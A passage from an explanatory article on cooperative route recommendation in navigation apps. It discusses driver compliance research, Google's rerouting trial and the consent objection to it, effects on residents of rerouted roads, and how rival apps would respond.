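Bang and colleagues tested it on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. Learning about compliance cut total travel time by only 0.2 per cent compared with assuming that everyone would obey, and the total was still about 2.5 per cent higher than with perfect compliance. They expect a larger benefit on more complex networks and among more varied drivers. Selfish routing took 77 per cent longer than perfect compliance, far more than any estimate for a whole city, so the grid is not a good guide to how much real drivers could save. The simulated drivers also had a built-in preference for following advice, which real drivers may not have.

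To learn who complies, the coordinator must sometimes recommend routes that drivers would not have chosen themselves. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) points out that the planner learns nothing from advising a driver to take the usual route, because the driver would have gone that way regardless. For this reason, the 88 per cent figure from Enschede is weak evidence of willingness to follow advice.

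Another option is to penalize refusal. In *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025), drivers have a digital wallet and lose tokens when they reject the socially optimal route. Like karma credits, these tokens are not money. But a driver who keeps refusing can run out of tokens, and the scheme then needs another penalty to influence him.

### Consent

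Smith (2026) stated the main objection in a headline on the conservative site RedState, *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. "The long way" is misleading for routes with similar travel times. The objection about consent is harder to dismiss, because people use a navigation app assuming it is looking for the best route for them, and they cannot easily check. Arora and Kreidieh do not say whether Google told drivers or the cities about the trial.

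In Google's favour, each rerouted driver probably lost only seconds. Drivers were free to take another route, and they benefited when the software moved other people out of their way. Companies also routinely change their routing software without asking. But these arguments depend on the detours staying short, and Google alone decides how short. Cornacchia and colleagues had written that large experiments on real roads would require drivers' explicit consent.

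The scheme could still work if the app asked drivers before rerouting them. Çolak and colleagues illustrate an app that openly offers three routes from Union Square to San Francisco's airport, which take 20, 22 and 25 minutes depending on how much weight each gives to other drivers. If 31 per cent of drivers accepted such an offer, as in Enschede, an app would have to make it on six or seven per cent of trips to reroute the 2 per cent that Google did. More drivers might accept if the alternative route took only a few seconds longer.

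Asking drivers for consent would still leave out the people who live along the roads that receive the traffic. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026, in an error unrelated to the trial, Google Maps showed Scotland's A9 as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Residents of three Perthshire villages could not leave home by car. The trial favoured rerouting onto similar types of road, which reduces this risk, and a city that knew about the rerouting could also say which streets to avoid.

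### What rival apps would do

When 60 drivers leave road A for B, A becomes 54 seconds quicker than B. A rival app that looks only for the quickest route will send its users from B to A until the two roads take equally long, which eliminates the whole saving. The trial's results already include some of this response, since other apps could react to clearer roads on the same day, but not what rivals might do if the modified routing were permanent and their engineers could plan for it.

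Having several apps does not by itself spread traffic out. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes the services recommended for the same trips overlapped by 76 per cent on average, because the services all choose routes by similar criteria. In 2018 Bayen suggested that apps should deliberately send drivers along different routes, which he thought would require the companies to cooperate. Route Fifty called such cooperation a tough sell in such a competitive industry. Bayen later worked with Google on the trial.

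A company that acts alone also risks losing users if they learn that another app offers faster routes. Keeping detours almost as quick as the original routes reduces that risk, but it also limits how much traffic the app can reroute and how much time it can save.
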